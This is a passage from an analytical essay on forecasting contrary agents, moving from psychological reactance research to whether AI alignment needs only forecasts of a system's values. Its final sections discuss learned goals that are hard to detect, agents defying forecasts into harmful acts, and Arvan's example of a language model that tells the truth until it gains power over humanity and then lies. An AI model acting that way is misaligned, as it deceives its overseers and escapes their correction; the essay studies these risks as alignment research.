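The waiter could stop talking about the diner's character and see whether she starts defying his forecasts of her orders again. If she does, her contrariness was probably only masked. This test isn't conclusive, because a fink might restore the disposition afterwards, as when someone resets a circuit breaker. Lewis could compare the sorcerer's glass with an identical, unprotected one. The waiter has no duplicate diner, so he can at best compare her orders on evenings when he describes her character with those on evenings when he doesn't.

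The sorcerer interferes with the glass from outside, but the diner's reason for complying is part of her own character. Philosophers disagree about whether a fink or mask can be internal. Kittle (2015) discusses Randolph Clarke's example of a strong man who would lose his strength whenever he touched a heavy object, because of some property of his own body. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones too. But Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, develops Sungho Choi's suggestion that dispositions cannot have internal finks.

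Lewis's own theory allows internal finks. On this theory, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it has a property that would produce the response if the thing kept it for long enough. One glass can therefore be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, if one of its properties would cause it to break and another would remove that property first. Similarly, a diner who would lose her contrariness on hearing it described could be both contrary and not contrary towards the waiter who describes it.

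If Handfield is right, we should instead say she has a single, more complicated disposition to defy forecasts of her orders unless someone has just described her as contrary. Both accounts predict the same orders, so the waiter doesn't have to choose between them. But he does need to know about the exception, and even watching her defy a thousand forecasts of her orders would give him no direct evidence of how she would react to hearing that she always does so.

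## Contrariness as a measured trait in people

The diner was invented to be contrary, so she can't show whether real people have lasting characters of this kind. Psychologists have studied something close to contrariness since 1966, when Jack Brehm published *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*. Most of their evidence is about how people respond to bans, orders and advice, and very little is about how people respond to hearing a prediction of their own choice.

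### Reactance

Brehm assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that they often want to regain a freedom that is threatened or removed. He called this motivation reactance. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the theory, divides the process into four steps: someone has a freedom, something threatens it, the threat arouses reactance, and the person tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way to restore it is to do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. For example, underage college students drank more after the drinking age went up from 18 to 21.

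A diner who is told "you'll have the fish" may feel pressured, even though a forecast isn't an order, and choose stew to reassert her freedom. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, people also relieve reactance by being hostile to whoever threatened their freedom, or by encouraging someone else to do what they can't. If nothing works, they may stop resisting and feel helpless. So a strongly reactant diner might insult the waiter but still eat the fish, as predicted.

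Open defiance is also less common than the theory might suggest. People who are angered by a message tend to be less persuaded by it, but the correlation is only about −0.2, and someone can be unpersuaded without doing the opposite. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of health studies covering 10,658 people, describes earlier findings on how reactance affects persuasion as inconsistent. *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a master's thesis, repeated the method of a 1968 experiment by Sensenig and Brehm, but its main analysis didn't support their claim that people's attitudes move away from a threatening message.

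### Measuring who is prone to it

Brehm treated reactance as a temporary state. Clinical psychologists later suggested that some people are consistently quicker than others to see a threat to their freedom, and called this tendency trait reactance. The best-known questionnaire for it is the 14-item Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which Hong and Page published in 1989. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* used an 11-item version, in which people rate statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I find contradicting others stimulating". Finding it stimulating to contradict others is close to what Scriven meant by valuing surprise, but no item measures how people feel about being predicted.

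Researchers often report a scale's reliability as a coefficient called alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation* gives alphas of 0.81 and 0.80 for the whole Hong scale in two Australian studies. The scale's four parts cover restricted choice, compliance, influence from others, and advice. In an American sample, the alphas for these parts were only 0.48 to 0.63, below the conventional minimum of 0.70, so the scale is a poor way to find out which kinds of pressure a particular person resists.

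An alpha of 0.8 doesn't show that the answers reflect a single trait. Rosenberg and colleagues cite recent work in which a single factor fitted the scale but explained little of the variation in answers. Alpha also doesn't show whether someone would get a similar score next year.

*Trait reactance as psychological motivation to reject vaccination* (2023) is more informative about whether the trait lasts. It measured people's trait reactance before the Covid-19 pandemic and compared it with their willingness to be vaccinated up to two years later, in samples of 199 and 293. People with higher scores were less willing. Their earlier answers can't have reflected feelings about a Covid vaccine, so the questionnaire must have measured something that lasted. But the study covers only vaccination, and an official recommendation to get vaccinated isn't a forecast.

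Some researchers doubt that reactance is a useful trait. Anca Miron and Brehm himself argued in 2006 that the trait scales explain little and might only measure negative feeling. Psychotherapy gives another reason for doubt. If a patient reliably did the opposite of what she was told, a therapist could get her to give up a symptom by encouraging it. Therapists have tried this method, called paradoxical intervention, and Rosenberg and colleagues report inconsistent results.

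### People who hear a forecast of their own choice

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, came closest to testing the diner's situation. They gave each of 754 people 200 points, worth £2, and asked how many they would give to a stranger. A program had used each person's age, education and other details to forecast whether they would give 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. Some people saw their forecast before deciding, while others learned only that the program existed.

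Gorny and colleagues expected defiance because, in their model, people like to believe they have free will and treat their own departure from a forecast as evidence of it. So someone who hears a correct forecast of how much she was going to give has a reason to give a different amount. This motive works like Scriven's value of surprise, except that she gains reassurance that she has free will.

They didn't find this in their preregistered test. They measured how far each gift fell outside the forecast range, counting gifts below the range as negative and gifts inside it as zero. The average was −4.3 percentage points among people who got the forecast directly from the program and −2.9 among those who got no forecast, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Gifts above and below the range partly cancel out in this average, so it could miss some defiance.

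We can't count defiers by counting wrong forecasts, because the program was often wrong anyway. In the whole experiment, 294 of the 754 people (39%) gave an amount outside the range forecast for them, including people who never saw a forecast. But the program had already been wrong about 38% of the time on data from earlier experiments. Always forecasting the middle range would have been more accurate, since about 70% of the gifts in those experiments fell there.

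People who saw a forecast gave less. Those who got it directly from the program gave an average of 31.5% of their points, compared with 35.8% among people who got none (p = 0.02). This isn't clearly defiance, because someone whose forecast is 51 to 100 points can cut her gift from 100 to 60, keeping 40 points for herself, and the forecast will still be correct.

The most revealing result is from a group in which a human overseer had decided to withhold the forecast. Their gifts averaged 6.9 percentage points below the forecast range, further below than in any other group. They can't have been defying a forecast they had never seen, though they may have resented being refused it.

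Gorny and colleagues then looked at the 346 people who scored above the median on the Hong scale. Within this half, people who got their forecast straight from the program ended up 3.6 points further below their range than people who got none, and this difference was statistically significant. People with lower scores showed no significant effect. This is the best available hint that trait reactance predicts who will defy a forecast, but it is a weak one:

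- The comparison was exploratory, and a significant result in one half alongside an insignificant one in the other doesn't show that the halves differ.
- People filled in the questionnaire after making their choice, so someone who had just defied a forecast might have described herself as more defiant.
- Even among the high scorers, knowing which treatment people received explained only about 3% of the variation in how far they strayed.

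Gorny and colleagues also describe an older experiment by Hannah and colleagues (1975), who gave people a personality test and then asked them to choose repeatedly between two card designs. People chose the opposite of what the experimenters predicted more often when the experimenters claimed medium or high accuracy than when they claimed low accuracy. This fits the idea that an accurate forecaster is a bigger threat to freedom. But the experimenters had deceived people about the predictions, and people lost nothing by choosing either card.

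Many people behave quite differently when money is at stake and the forecast is hidden. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 people, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In the basic version, Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has forecast that you will take only Box B, and nothing if it has forecast that you will take both. You don't know the forecast, and you can't change what is in the boxes.

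Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking only Box B. Even so, 41% of people in the first study took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled it. In the second study, 42% to 45% did so with a pretend AI system, which forecast nothing, and 15% with a random process. Naito and Shirado think many of these people treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI system had forecast. Such a person is trying to make the forecast correct, which is nearly the opposite of what the diner wants.

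In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the forecast after each one. The supposed AI system always forecast "both boxes" for one group and always "only Box B" for the other. Its accuracy across the two groups rose from 51% to 59%, though it never changed its forecasts. Money explains some of the increase, because people in the first group got nothing if they took only Box B. In the second group, taking both boxes would have proved the forecast wrong and earned an extra dollar, but the share who took only Box B stayed about the same. If many of them had been contrary and noticed the pattern, that share should have fallen.

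None of these experiments is a good test of whether a contrary trait predicts defiance of forecasts. A better one would measure the trait weeks beforehand, show accurate forecasts to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and penalize defiance. It would also have each participant make many choices, because a single choice is poor evidence about a person's character.

### One act and many acts

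Walter Mischel made psychologists take seriously the problem that personality questionnaires predict behavior poorly. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he reviewed decades of research and concluded that the correlation between people's questionnaire scores and their behavior was typically between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose that half of all diners score high on a contrariness scale and half defy the waiter. With a correlation of 0.3, 65% of the high scorers and 35% of the low scorers would defy him. A waiter who used diners' scores to predict who would defy him would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

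Seymour Epstein argued in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that a single act, like a single exam question, is a poor measure of a person because mood, hunger and luck affect it too much. He collected records of people's feelings and behavior over several weeks. Measures from two single days usually correlated below 0.3, while averages over about two weeks often correlated above 0.8.

We can see why with a standard formula. If any two acts by the same person correlate at r, the average of k acts correlates with the average of another k acts at

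kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and with one further act at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

The table shows the results if r is 0.2.

| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many further acts | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Mischel and Epstein were both right. As we watch more of someone's acts, our forecast of her average becomes nearly perfect, but the correlation between that forecast and her next act never rises above √0.2, or about 0.45.

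If people defy half of all forecasts on average, a correlation of 0.2 between acts means that individual rates of defiance have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. A fairly contrary person, one standard deviation above the average, would defy about 72% of forecasts. Even if we knew this person's rate exactly and always predicted defiance, we would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. The diner, who defies every forecast of her order, would be an extreme case in this population. Low correlations don't rule out such people, and a waiter who met one could forecast her defiance very well.

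### If-then profiles

Mischel came to think that all of these calculations discard the most useful information by treating occasions as similar. Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1994) observed children at a summer camp over six weeks and recorded how each child behaved in five kinds of situation, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. One child might be unusually aggressive when warned but not when teased, while another might do the reverse. The researchers compared each child's pattern on some occasions with that child's pattern on others, after allowing for how children typically behaved in each situation. The average correlation was roughly 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the behavior.

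Mischel and Shoda (1995) called these patterns "if ... then" profiles, such as "if an adult warns him, then he shouts." A profile is effectively a response function, but its inputs are situations instead of forecasts, and its outputs are tendencies instead of definite acts.

Suppose one customer defies 90% of waiters' forecasts and 10% of her brother's, while another does the reverse. If each hears as many forecasts from waiters as from her brother, both defy half overall and may well get the same score on a questionnaire. Someone who knew only these averages could predict any single choice no better than a coin toss, but would be right 90% of the time if they also knew each customer's separate rates for waiters and for her brother.

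Evidence is mixed on whether human contrariness is general or depends on the source and topic. *Does preference for self‐reliance moderate associations of health‐related social control* (2026) followed cardiac patients and people trying to quit smoking daily. On days when others put more pressure on them, they were more likely to show above-average reactance-related behavior, whether the pressure came from their partner or someone else. This suggests a fairly general response, though partners may push harder on days when someone is already resisting.

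Other results depend more on the situation. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling people that Covid vaccination was mandatory aroused more reactance than telling them it was voluntary, but only in people with high trait reactance. In an experiment by Rosenberg and Siegel (2021), people who felt safe and certain reacted most strongly to a controlling message, while people who felt uncertain reacted no more to it than to a supportive one. Naito and Shirado found that the source of a forecast also matters. In everyday scenarios modeled on the two boxes, such as a job interview, people chose the equivalent of taking only Box B in 37% of cases when a human expert had made the forecast and in 27% when an AI system had.

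The evidence is strongest that people differ in how readily they resist pressure, and that these differences can last for years. This gives some support to the premise that we can forecast a person's standing aim from past conduct. There is much less evidence that people who often resist have a general aim of defying forecasts, because hardly anyone has tested the same people with forecasts from different sources on different topics.

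A waiter who knows only that a customer scores high on Hong's scale should therefore expect her to defy his prediction only slightly more often than other customers would. He would learn more by asking his colleagues what she ordered the last few times they told her their predictions.

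## Whether alignment needs only forecasts of values

Developers could lose a great deal by misjudging a powerful AI system, and a system's individual acts become harder to foresee as it gets better at its work. Many people in AI safety have hoped to avoid this problem by forecasting only what a system values.

### Forecasting the outcome without the moves

AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, made moves that its developers couldn't have predicted, but the developers could still predict that its moves would tend towards winning. The argument is that if a system is pursuing a goal we share, we don't need to foresee how it will do so.

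*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, argues that a forecast like this has real content. Yudkowsky can't tell what the chess champion Garry Kasparov will play next. If he had to guess, he would pick the move that looked best to Yudkowsky himself, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still make a testable prediction, that the game will end in a position where Kasparov has won.

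Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport can be confident of arriving even if he can't predict a single turn and doesn't know where in the city they started. But he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the roads.

The article *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to every move that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, might make next. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are identical for the two players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect it has found something you missed, whereas you assume the same move by RandomBlue is a blunder. So if you know an agent's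 aims and skill, you can draw conclusions that don't follow from your forecasts of its individual moves.

Anyone who approves the design of a system smarter than themselves has to rely on this kind of knowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) summarizes a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about AI systems that build their own successors. They argue that such a system must reason abstractly about its successor, because if it could predict the successor's acts in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a rule that this reasoning should mention the successor's specific acts only inside quantifiers. The designer tries to establish that every act the successor takes will meet a certain condition, rather than predict which acts it will take.

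### Three views of a utility function

In a 2023 essay for a contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum called the AlphaGo argument "intriguing but fallacious". They start with a target set, the outcomes a safety effort aims for. This might be as modest as human survival or as specific as a system never lying to its operators. They agree that nobody needs to predict every output, since this would defeat the purpose of building the system. But they say we need to predict whether its behavior will tend to produce outcomes in the target set. They call this the prediction problem and consider it more fundamental than alignment.

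Knowing the system's utility function might seem to solve the prediction problem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it doesn't, on any of three views of what a utility function is:

- It may be a summary of behavior. Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. On this view, whether a system wants to hurt people depends on whether it tends to hurt them, which is what we were trying to predict.
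- It may be something the system learns in training. A robot that learns to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red floors. If we let it out and give it red paint, it may start painting the ground. We seem to need a forecast of its behavior to find out what it learned.
- It may be something that engineers build in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing a built-in utility function would solve the problem, but they call such functions a technological fantasy. Developers train the most promising systems by minimizing an error function, which reveals little about what the finished system will do.

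The circularity in the first view is less of a problem than it looks. We can use the carrots a rabbit has eaten to forecast the ones it will eat, just as a waiter can infer from past dinners that a customer is contrary. Such a summary of past behavior becomes unreliable when circumstances change, as they do for the robot with the paint.

The third view explains why chess and Go are such persuasive examples. Deep Blue's programmers could study how it searched through possible moves and conclude that it would steer towards a win. People also wrote the rules that define winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are therefore right that confidence about a chess program doesn't automatically carry over to a system that acquired its goals in training. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter restatement, Kuhn adds that we can find out what a chess program has learned by running it, but that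 doing this with a powerful general system would be dangerous.

The second view is the hardest to answer. It shows that learned goals are difficult to discover, but not that forecasting acts is the only way to discover them. A later essay that Hellrigel-Holderbaum posted, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, lists three approaches. Developers could find a training method that reliably produces a known goal, read the goal from the system's internal workings, or test its behavior somewhere secure. Only the third relies on behavior. According to the essay, no one could yet do either of the first two, but it concludes only that alignment requires predicting a system's acts or its goals. This is a weaker claim than saying that predicting its goals always requires predicting its acts.

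The two sides disagree less than the word "fallacious" suggests, since neither thinks anyone must predict the system's next act. Both need a forecast of how the system is disposed to act in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's best point is that calling this forecast knowledge of the system's values doesn't make it any easier to produce.

### The self-prediction argument

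Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that there may be no way to prove that a highly intelligent system will stay within the target set:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the results of its own deliberation before it deliberates.
2. If a procedure existed for proving the system safe, the system could run it on itself. It would then know in advance the results of any deliberation that could lead it out of the target set.
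3. So no such procedure exists.

They admit that the first premise rests on intuition. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and they think an agent can't skip the weighing and still get the result, even if the process is deterministic. Someone with a perfect scan of your brain might predict whether you will have pasta or ratatouille, but you would need much more computation to work this out from the scan than to decide. To support the second premise, they say that a safety procedure would have to be simpler than the system it checks, and that an intelligent system can use anything sufficiently simpler than itself.

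The argument resembles Scriven's theorem because both assume that the agent has the means to duplicate the forecast. Unlike Scriven's, this argument doesn't need a contrary agent, only one that learns the result too early.

Lewis and Richardson objected to Scriven that the predictor might be able to calculate more than the agent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a similar objection, that a safety procedure might be too complex for the system to run. They reply that a procedure this complex might itself be a general intelligence that needed checking, and that nobody has shown how to build one this complex that isn't intelligent. They also consider preventing the system from running the procedure, perhaps by hiding the system's own code from it, but they doubt that anyone could build a flexible learner that was unable to learn one fairly simple thing.

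The first premise seems doubtful when we apply it to a set of acts instead of a single act. A diner deciding between fish and stew doesn't know which she will order, but she can be certain that she won't set fire to the tablecloth. She hasn't predicted the result of her deliberation, because she was never considering setting a fire. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum might reply that a highly intelligent system could have complex reasons for and against nearly anything, including harm. That may be true of some systems, but then the argument applies to those that treat serious harm as an open question, and alignment is largely an attempt to avoid building them.

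They concede that the argument doesn't affect probabilistic forecasts. People can often predict their own actions with high probability. For example, someone can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. So the argument, if it works, rules out only proofs of safety.

They have two remaining worries about relying on probabilities. One is that the stakes are high enough to require forecasts with provable error margins, and they know of no reliable way to produce these for systems likely to be generally intelligent. The other comes from the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to mean that anything controlling a system subject to random disturbances must share that system's structure. A controller for an advanced AI system would then be about as complex as the system, and might be just as dangerous.

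The worry about error margins is serious, but the one about regulators seems too strong, because a thermostat can control a room's temperature without resembling the room in any other respect. How much a controller has to model depends on what it controls.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run, because such an algorithm could also solve Turing's halting problem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave like a calculator, either, but people still build reliable calculators. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the result puts the burden of proof on developers to show that their particular system lacks the features that make programs unpredictable in general.

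### What the critics replied

One of the two main objections readers raised to Kuhn's *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* came from shminux, who pointed out that "inherently unpredictable" doesn't imply "inherently unsafe" unless we define safety, which Kuhn hadn't done. Unpredictability would be terrible if nearly everything a superintelligent system might do were catastrophic, but shminux said that nobody had formalized this assumption. Kuhn replied that he needed only the weaker assumption that a system is dangerous if we don't know its utility function.

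Another reader said that most people working on alignment had long ago given up on guarantees, so it was not news that guarantees are impossible. *Position Paper* (2025) similarly says that the goal of perfect alignment misunderstands the nature of general intelligence. Kuhn answered the reader that his point was about prediction rather than certainty. He wrote that however pessimistic we already are, we should become more so once we realize that alignment requires predicting what an AI system will do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who posts as Max_He-Ho, called the argument mostly an attempt at "deconfusion" and agreed with shminux that estimating the chance of disaster would require a definition of the safe possibilities.

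Kuhn's answer should worry anyone who thought values were easy to engineer, but it gives less reason for pessimism to those who already thought the hard part was discovering a system's values.

The request for a definition matters more, because the number of safe acts affects how difficult the forecast is. Suppose a system has a hundred equally likely acts. If only one is safe, forecasting that the system will do something safe amounts to naming the act. If 99 are safe, the same forecast adds almost no information. It may still be hard to justify, because we have to be sure the system won't do the hundredth, but we can ignore how it chooses among the other 99.

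### Yampolskiy on acts and goals

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system. But a superintelligent system is by definition smarter than any person.

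A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an online encyclopedia entry on the same idea, noticed a gap in this reasoning. With enough paper and time, someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and predict every move. That person could then play like Deep Blue, though much too slowly for a game. So the proof needs a time limit or a rule against running a copy of the system.

Even with such a limit, the proof applies only to someone who predicts all of the system's decisions. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, despite being a much weaker player.

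Yampolskiy himself accepts that we can predict better than chance, and can typically predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the intermediate steps. He concludes that AI can be made safer but not completely safe. His claim about acts is therefore compatible with the AlphaGo argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that this kind of uncertainty already appears wherever an AI system is more capable than people in its field, so developers can't treat it as a problem for the distant future.

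Yampolskiy's most useful claim here is that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and most of them are unsafe, usually because of side effects. For example, a friend could get you to the airport on time but hit a cyclist on the way. Knowing that a system will achieve a goal we like isn't enough if we don't know what else it will do, so the safe set must account for side effects as well as final results.

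AlphaGo and the diner are also unpredictable for different reasons. AlphaGo's moves are hard to predict because it plays better than we do. If somebody announced its next move, it would still play whichever move it calculated to be best, because its goal has nothing to do with forecasts. The diner's goals do involve forecasts, so we can't assume that her behavior will stay acceptable whatever we tell her.

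### Defiance within the safe set

Call the safe set S. A system is safe, as far as forecasts are concerned, if

f(p) is in S for every forecast p that it might learn,

and if its act is also in S when it learns no forecast. The act appears only inside a quantifier, as in the rule for reasoning about successors. Nobody has to name it, and no forecast of it has to come true. A machine that always flashes red is perfectly predictable but unsafe if red is the harmful color.

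An agent can defy every forecast of a particular act and still meet this condition. Suppose that the diner's salad contains nuts, and that ordering it would put the allergic man at the next table in hospital. She knows this, but she still values the fish at 10, the stew at 7, the salad at 4 and surprising the waiter at 7. Whichever dish the waiter predicts, she proves him wrong by ordering the fish or the stew, and the allergic man is unharmed.

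If an agent prefers at least two safe acts to every harmful one, no forecast of a single act can make it do harm, however much it values surprise. The forecaster can name only one of the safe acts. Doing another is then just as surprising as doing harm, and the agent prefers it.

But suppose the waiter has heard about the allergy and makes a less specific prediction, "You'll have the fish or the stew." Neither order would now surprise him. The fish is worth 10 and the salad is worth 4 + 7 = 11, so she orders the salad.

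Now suppose she cares about the man at the next table, so the salad is worth −50 to her. Defying the waiter would be worth −50 + 7 = −43, so she orders the fish.

| The waiter announces | Her order if the salad is worth 4 | Her order if the salad is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fish | Fish |
| "Fish" | Stew | Stew |
| "Stew" | Fish | Fish |
| "Salad" | Fish | Fish |
| "Fish or stew" | Salad | Fish |

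The two versions of the diner differ only in the last row. A waiter who tested her with every forecast of a single dish would find no difference between them.

### How strong the values must be

The general condition, ignoring ties, is

value of surprise < value of the best safe act − value of the best harmful act,

where "best" means most valuable to the agent. If this holds, no forecast can make the agent do harm, because a surprise adds at most s to a harmful act and never makes a safe act worse. If it fails, at least one forecast can. Someone only has to announce that the agent will do something safe, which makes every harmful act a surprise and every safe act a disappointment.

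For an agent that doesn't care about forecasts, s is zero, and the condition requires only that it prefer some safe act to every harmful one. This is roughly what people mean when they say that knowing a system's values is enough. A contrary agent has to prefer the safe act by a margin larger than s. If s is 7, the margin of 6 in the first version of the diner is too small, but the margin of 60 in the second is large enough.

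Both versions value the same things and rank the three dishes in the same order. We therefore can't tell which version is safe from a list of values, even a ranked one. We need to know how strong the values are relative to each other. Measuring this from behavior is harder than making a list, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) warns that a sample of outputs doesn't even uniquely identify the dispositions behind them.

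We don't always need precise measurements, however. With a margin of 60, the waiter could underestimate s by a factor of eight and the man at the next table would still be safe, but with a margin of 8, even a small error could put him in hospital. The provable error margins that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask for would be most valuable when the safety margin is small.

Several things can use up the margin:

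- There may be more than one audience. If the diner values surprising each person separately at 7, eight people who announce that she will avoid the salad make it worth −50 + 56 = 6 to her, and she still orders the fish. A ninth makes it worth 13, and she orders the salad.
- Some surprises may be worth more than others, as Scriven allowed. The condition has to use the value of surprising people with the harmful act, and an agent might find that surprise especially attractive.
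- A more capable agent has more options. If it discovers a harmful act worth 9 to it, when its best safe act is worth 10, the margin falls to 1 although none of its values have changed.

The last of these is close to an argument in *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*. The essay argues that training is likely to give a system a goal slightly different from the one we wanted, and that a more capable system is more likely to pursue this goal to the point where the results are bad for us. So developers need to know a system's goal more accurately as it becomes more capable. But a more capable system's wider range of options may also include better safe acts, so the margin for error about its goal needn't shrink.

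Developers would naturally want to make the forecast that triggers the problem, and they would find it difficult to keep secret. Like Scriven's insurance agent, a company reveals its forecast by acting on it. If it releases an AI system, it shows that it expects the system to behave acceptably, even if it never says so.

A compliant system has the opposite weakness, because it becomes dangerous if it learns a forecast that it will do harm. This may be a more realistic concern. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) claims in its subtitle that discourse about AI causes self-fulfilling alignment and misalignment. The safe-set condition covers both kinds of system, since it applies to every forecast they might learn.

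### Ruling out acts and knowing beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) formally defines an AI system as strongly predictable in a situation if we can rule out every act except one, and weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the acts we can rule out include all the unsafe ones.

They rule out an act by showing that the system must prefer some alternative, whichever possible model of the world it uses. The preference gap is how much it prefers that alternative. If the system chooses imperfectly and may overlook small differences, the gap must exceed a threshold, λ. For a contrary agent, the value it places on surprise acts as a similar threshold. In both cases, we can't rule out a harmful act just because the agent slightly prefers a safe one.

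They also show that knowing a system's values may not be enough to predict what it will do. They describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments to improve a health marker. Its experience is consistent with two accounts of how the treatments work. Developers want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. On one account, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. On the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Even developers who knew exactly what the system valued couldn't tell which treatment it would choose, because they wouldn't know which account it had learned.

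Likewise, the diner's concern for the man at the next table protects him only if she knows that the salad contains nuts. So to forecast that an agent will stay within the safe set, we need information about its beliefs as well as its values, including its beliefs about which acts are harmful. When a situation is simple and the agent certainly understands it, we can take its beliefs for granted, as Yudkowsky reasonably does when he assumes that Kasparov knows the rules of chess.

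### When the particular act matters

The airport forecast is reliable partly because the driver can correct his mistakes. Suppose the route has 20 junctions and he takes a wrong turn at one in ten. He will still arrive if he can always turn back, but if he can never turn back, he will arrive only 12% of the time (0.9^20). When an agent can't undo its mistakes, we can predict much less about where it will end up from knowing what it wants.

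If a system makes a single irreversible decision, we can't rely on its later acts to make up for a bad choice. AlphaGo's goal was to win all five of its games against Lee Sedol in 2016, but it lost one. The loss didn't matter much because AlphaGo won the other four. A forecast that a system tends to do the right thing is much less comforting when the system will face the decision only once.

Suppose an AI system controls three valves at a chemical plant, and during an emergency only valve B will prevent an explosion, so the safe set contains one act. A system that is counterpredictive over these three acts can't be safe here, because different announcements can lead any counterpredictive agent to perform at least two different acts.

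But a system that usually defies forecasts need not be counterpredictive in this case. Suppose that preventing the explosion is worth 10 to it, causing one is worth −50, and surprise is worth 7, as it is to the kinder diner. If an engineer announces "you will open valve B", opening B is worth 10 and opening another valve is worth −50 + 7 = −43, so the forecast comes true. If an explosion were worth 4 to the system, opening the wrong valve would be worth 4 + 7 = 11, and it would do that to prove the engineer wrong. When only one act is safe, and the agent and the forecaster both know which one it is, a contrary agent that prefers the safe act to a harmful surprise is therefore predictable as well as safe.

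Other people's plans can have the same effect. Suppose that valves A and B would both prevent the explosion, but A would flood the east building and B the west. Either valve is safe to open if the building it floods is empty. The engineer announces "valve A", the workers move from the east building to the west one, and the system opens valve B. Either valve could have been a safe choice before the announcement, but only valve A is safe once the workers have relied on the announcement. The condition is then that f(p) must be in S(p), the set of acts that are safe given that people have heard p. Knowing that the system will open a valve that stops the explosion doesn't tell the workers which building to leave, so they need an act-level forecast, and the system must act as forecast.

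Systems that must coordinate raise this problem even when they share all their goals. For example, two ships, each steered by its own AI system, might meet in a narrow channel. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they collide. We could know both systems' values perfectly and still not know which side they would choose.

A harbor controller can normally solve this by announcing "both ships will keep left". Suppose passing safely is worth 10 to each system and a collision is worth −50. A system that doesn't care about surprising the controller will keep left unless it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will go right. If each system also values surprising the controller at 7, this threshold falls to 44%. Both would also rather go right together (worth 17 to each) than left together (worth 10 to each). So each has a reason to suspect that the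 other will ignore the announcement, which makes the announcement less useful.

If surprise were worth more than 60 to each system, both would certainly go right and pass each other safely. But either of them would hit an ordinary ship that had relied on the controller and kept left.

In the comments on *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a reader asked whether AI systems would also struggle to predict each other's values and reactions, and so be less likely to act together. The reply was yes, though some systems might dominate others and force them to act together. Similarly, the ships could all obey a single pilot, but someone would still have to know that each ship would do what the pilot told it to.

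## Whether AI systems have dispositions stable enough to forecast

A pilot can rely on a ship's AI system only if the system will keep responding to orders much as it did in trials. We could stipulate that the diner's taste for surprise stays the same, but we have to investigate whether an AI system's dispositions are stable.

### Two functions that fit the same data

Some people think that watching what an AI system does cannot show whether its dispositions are stable enough to forecast. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, Arvan (2025) compares two functions that a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to do so until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals.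 Every answer the model gives before that midnight fits both functions equally well, so no earlier test can show which it learned. That date has passed without such a takeover, but the argument works just as well with a later one.

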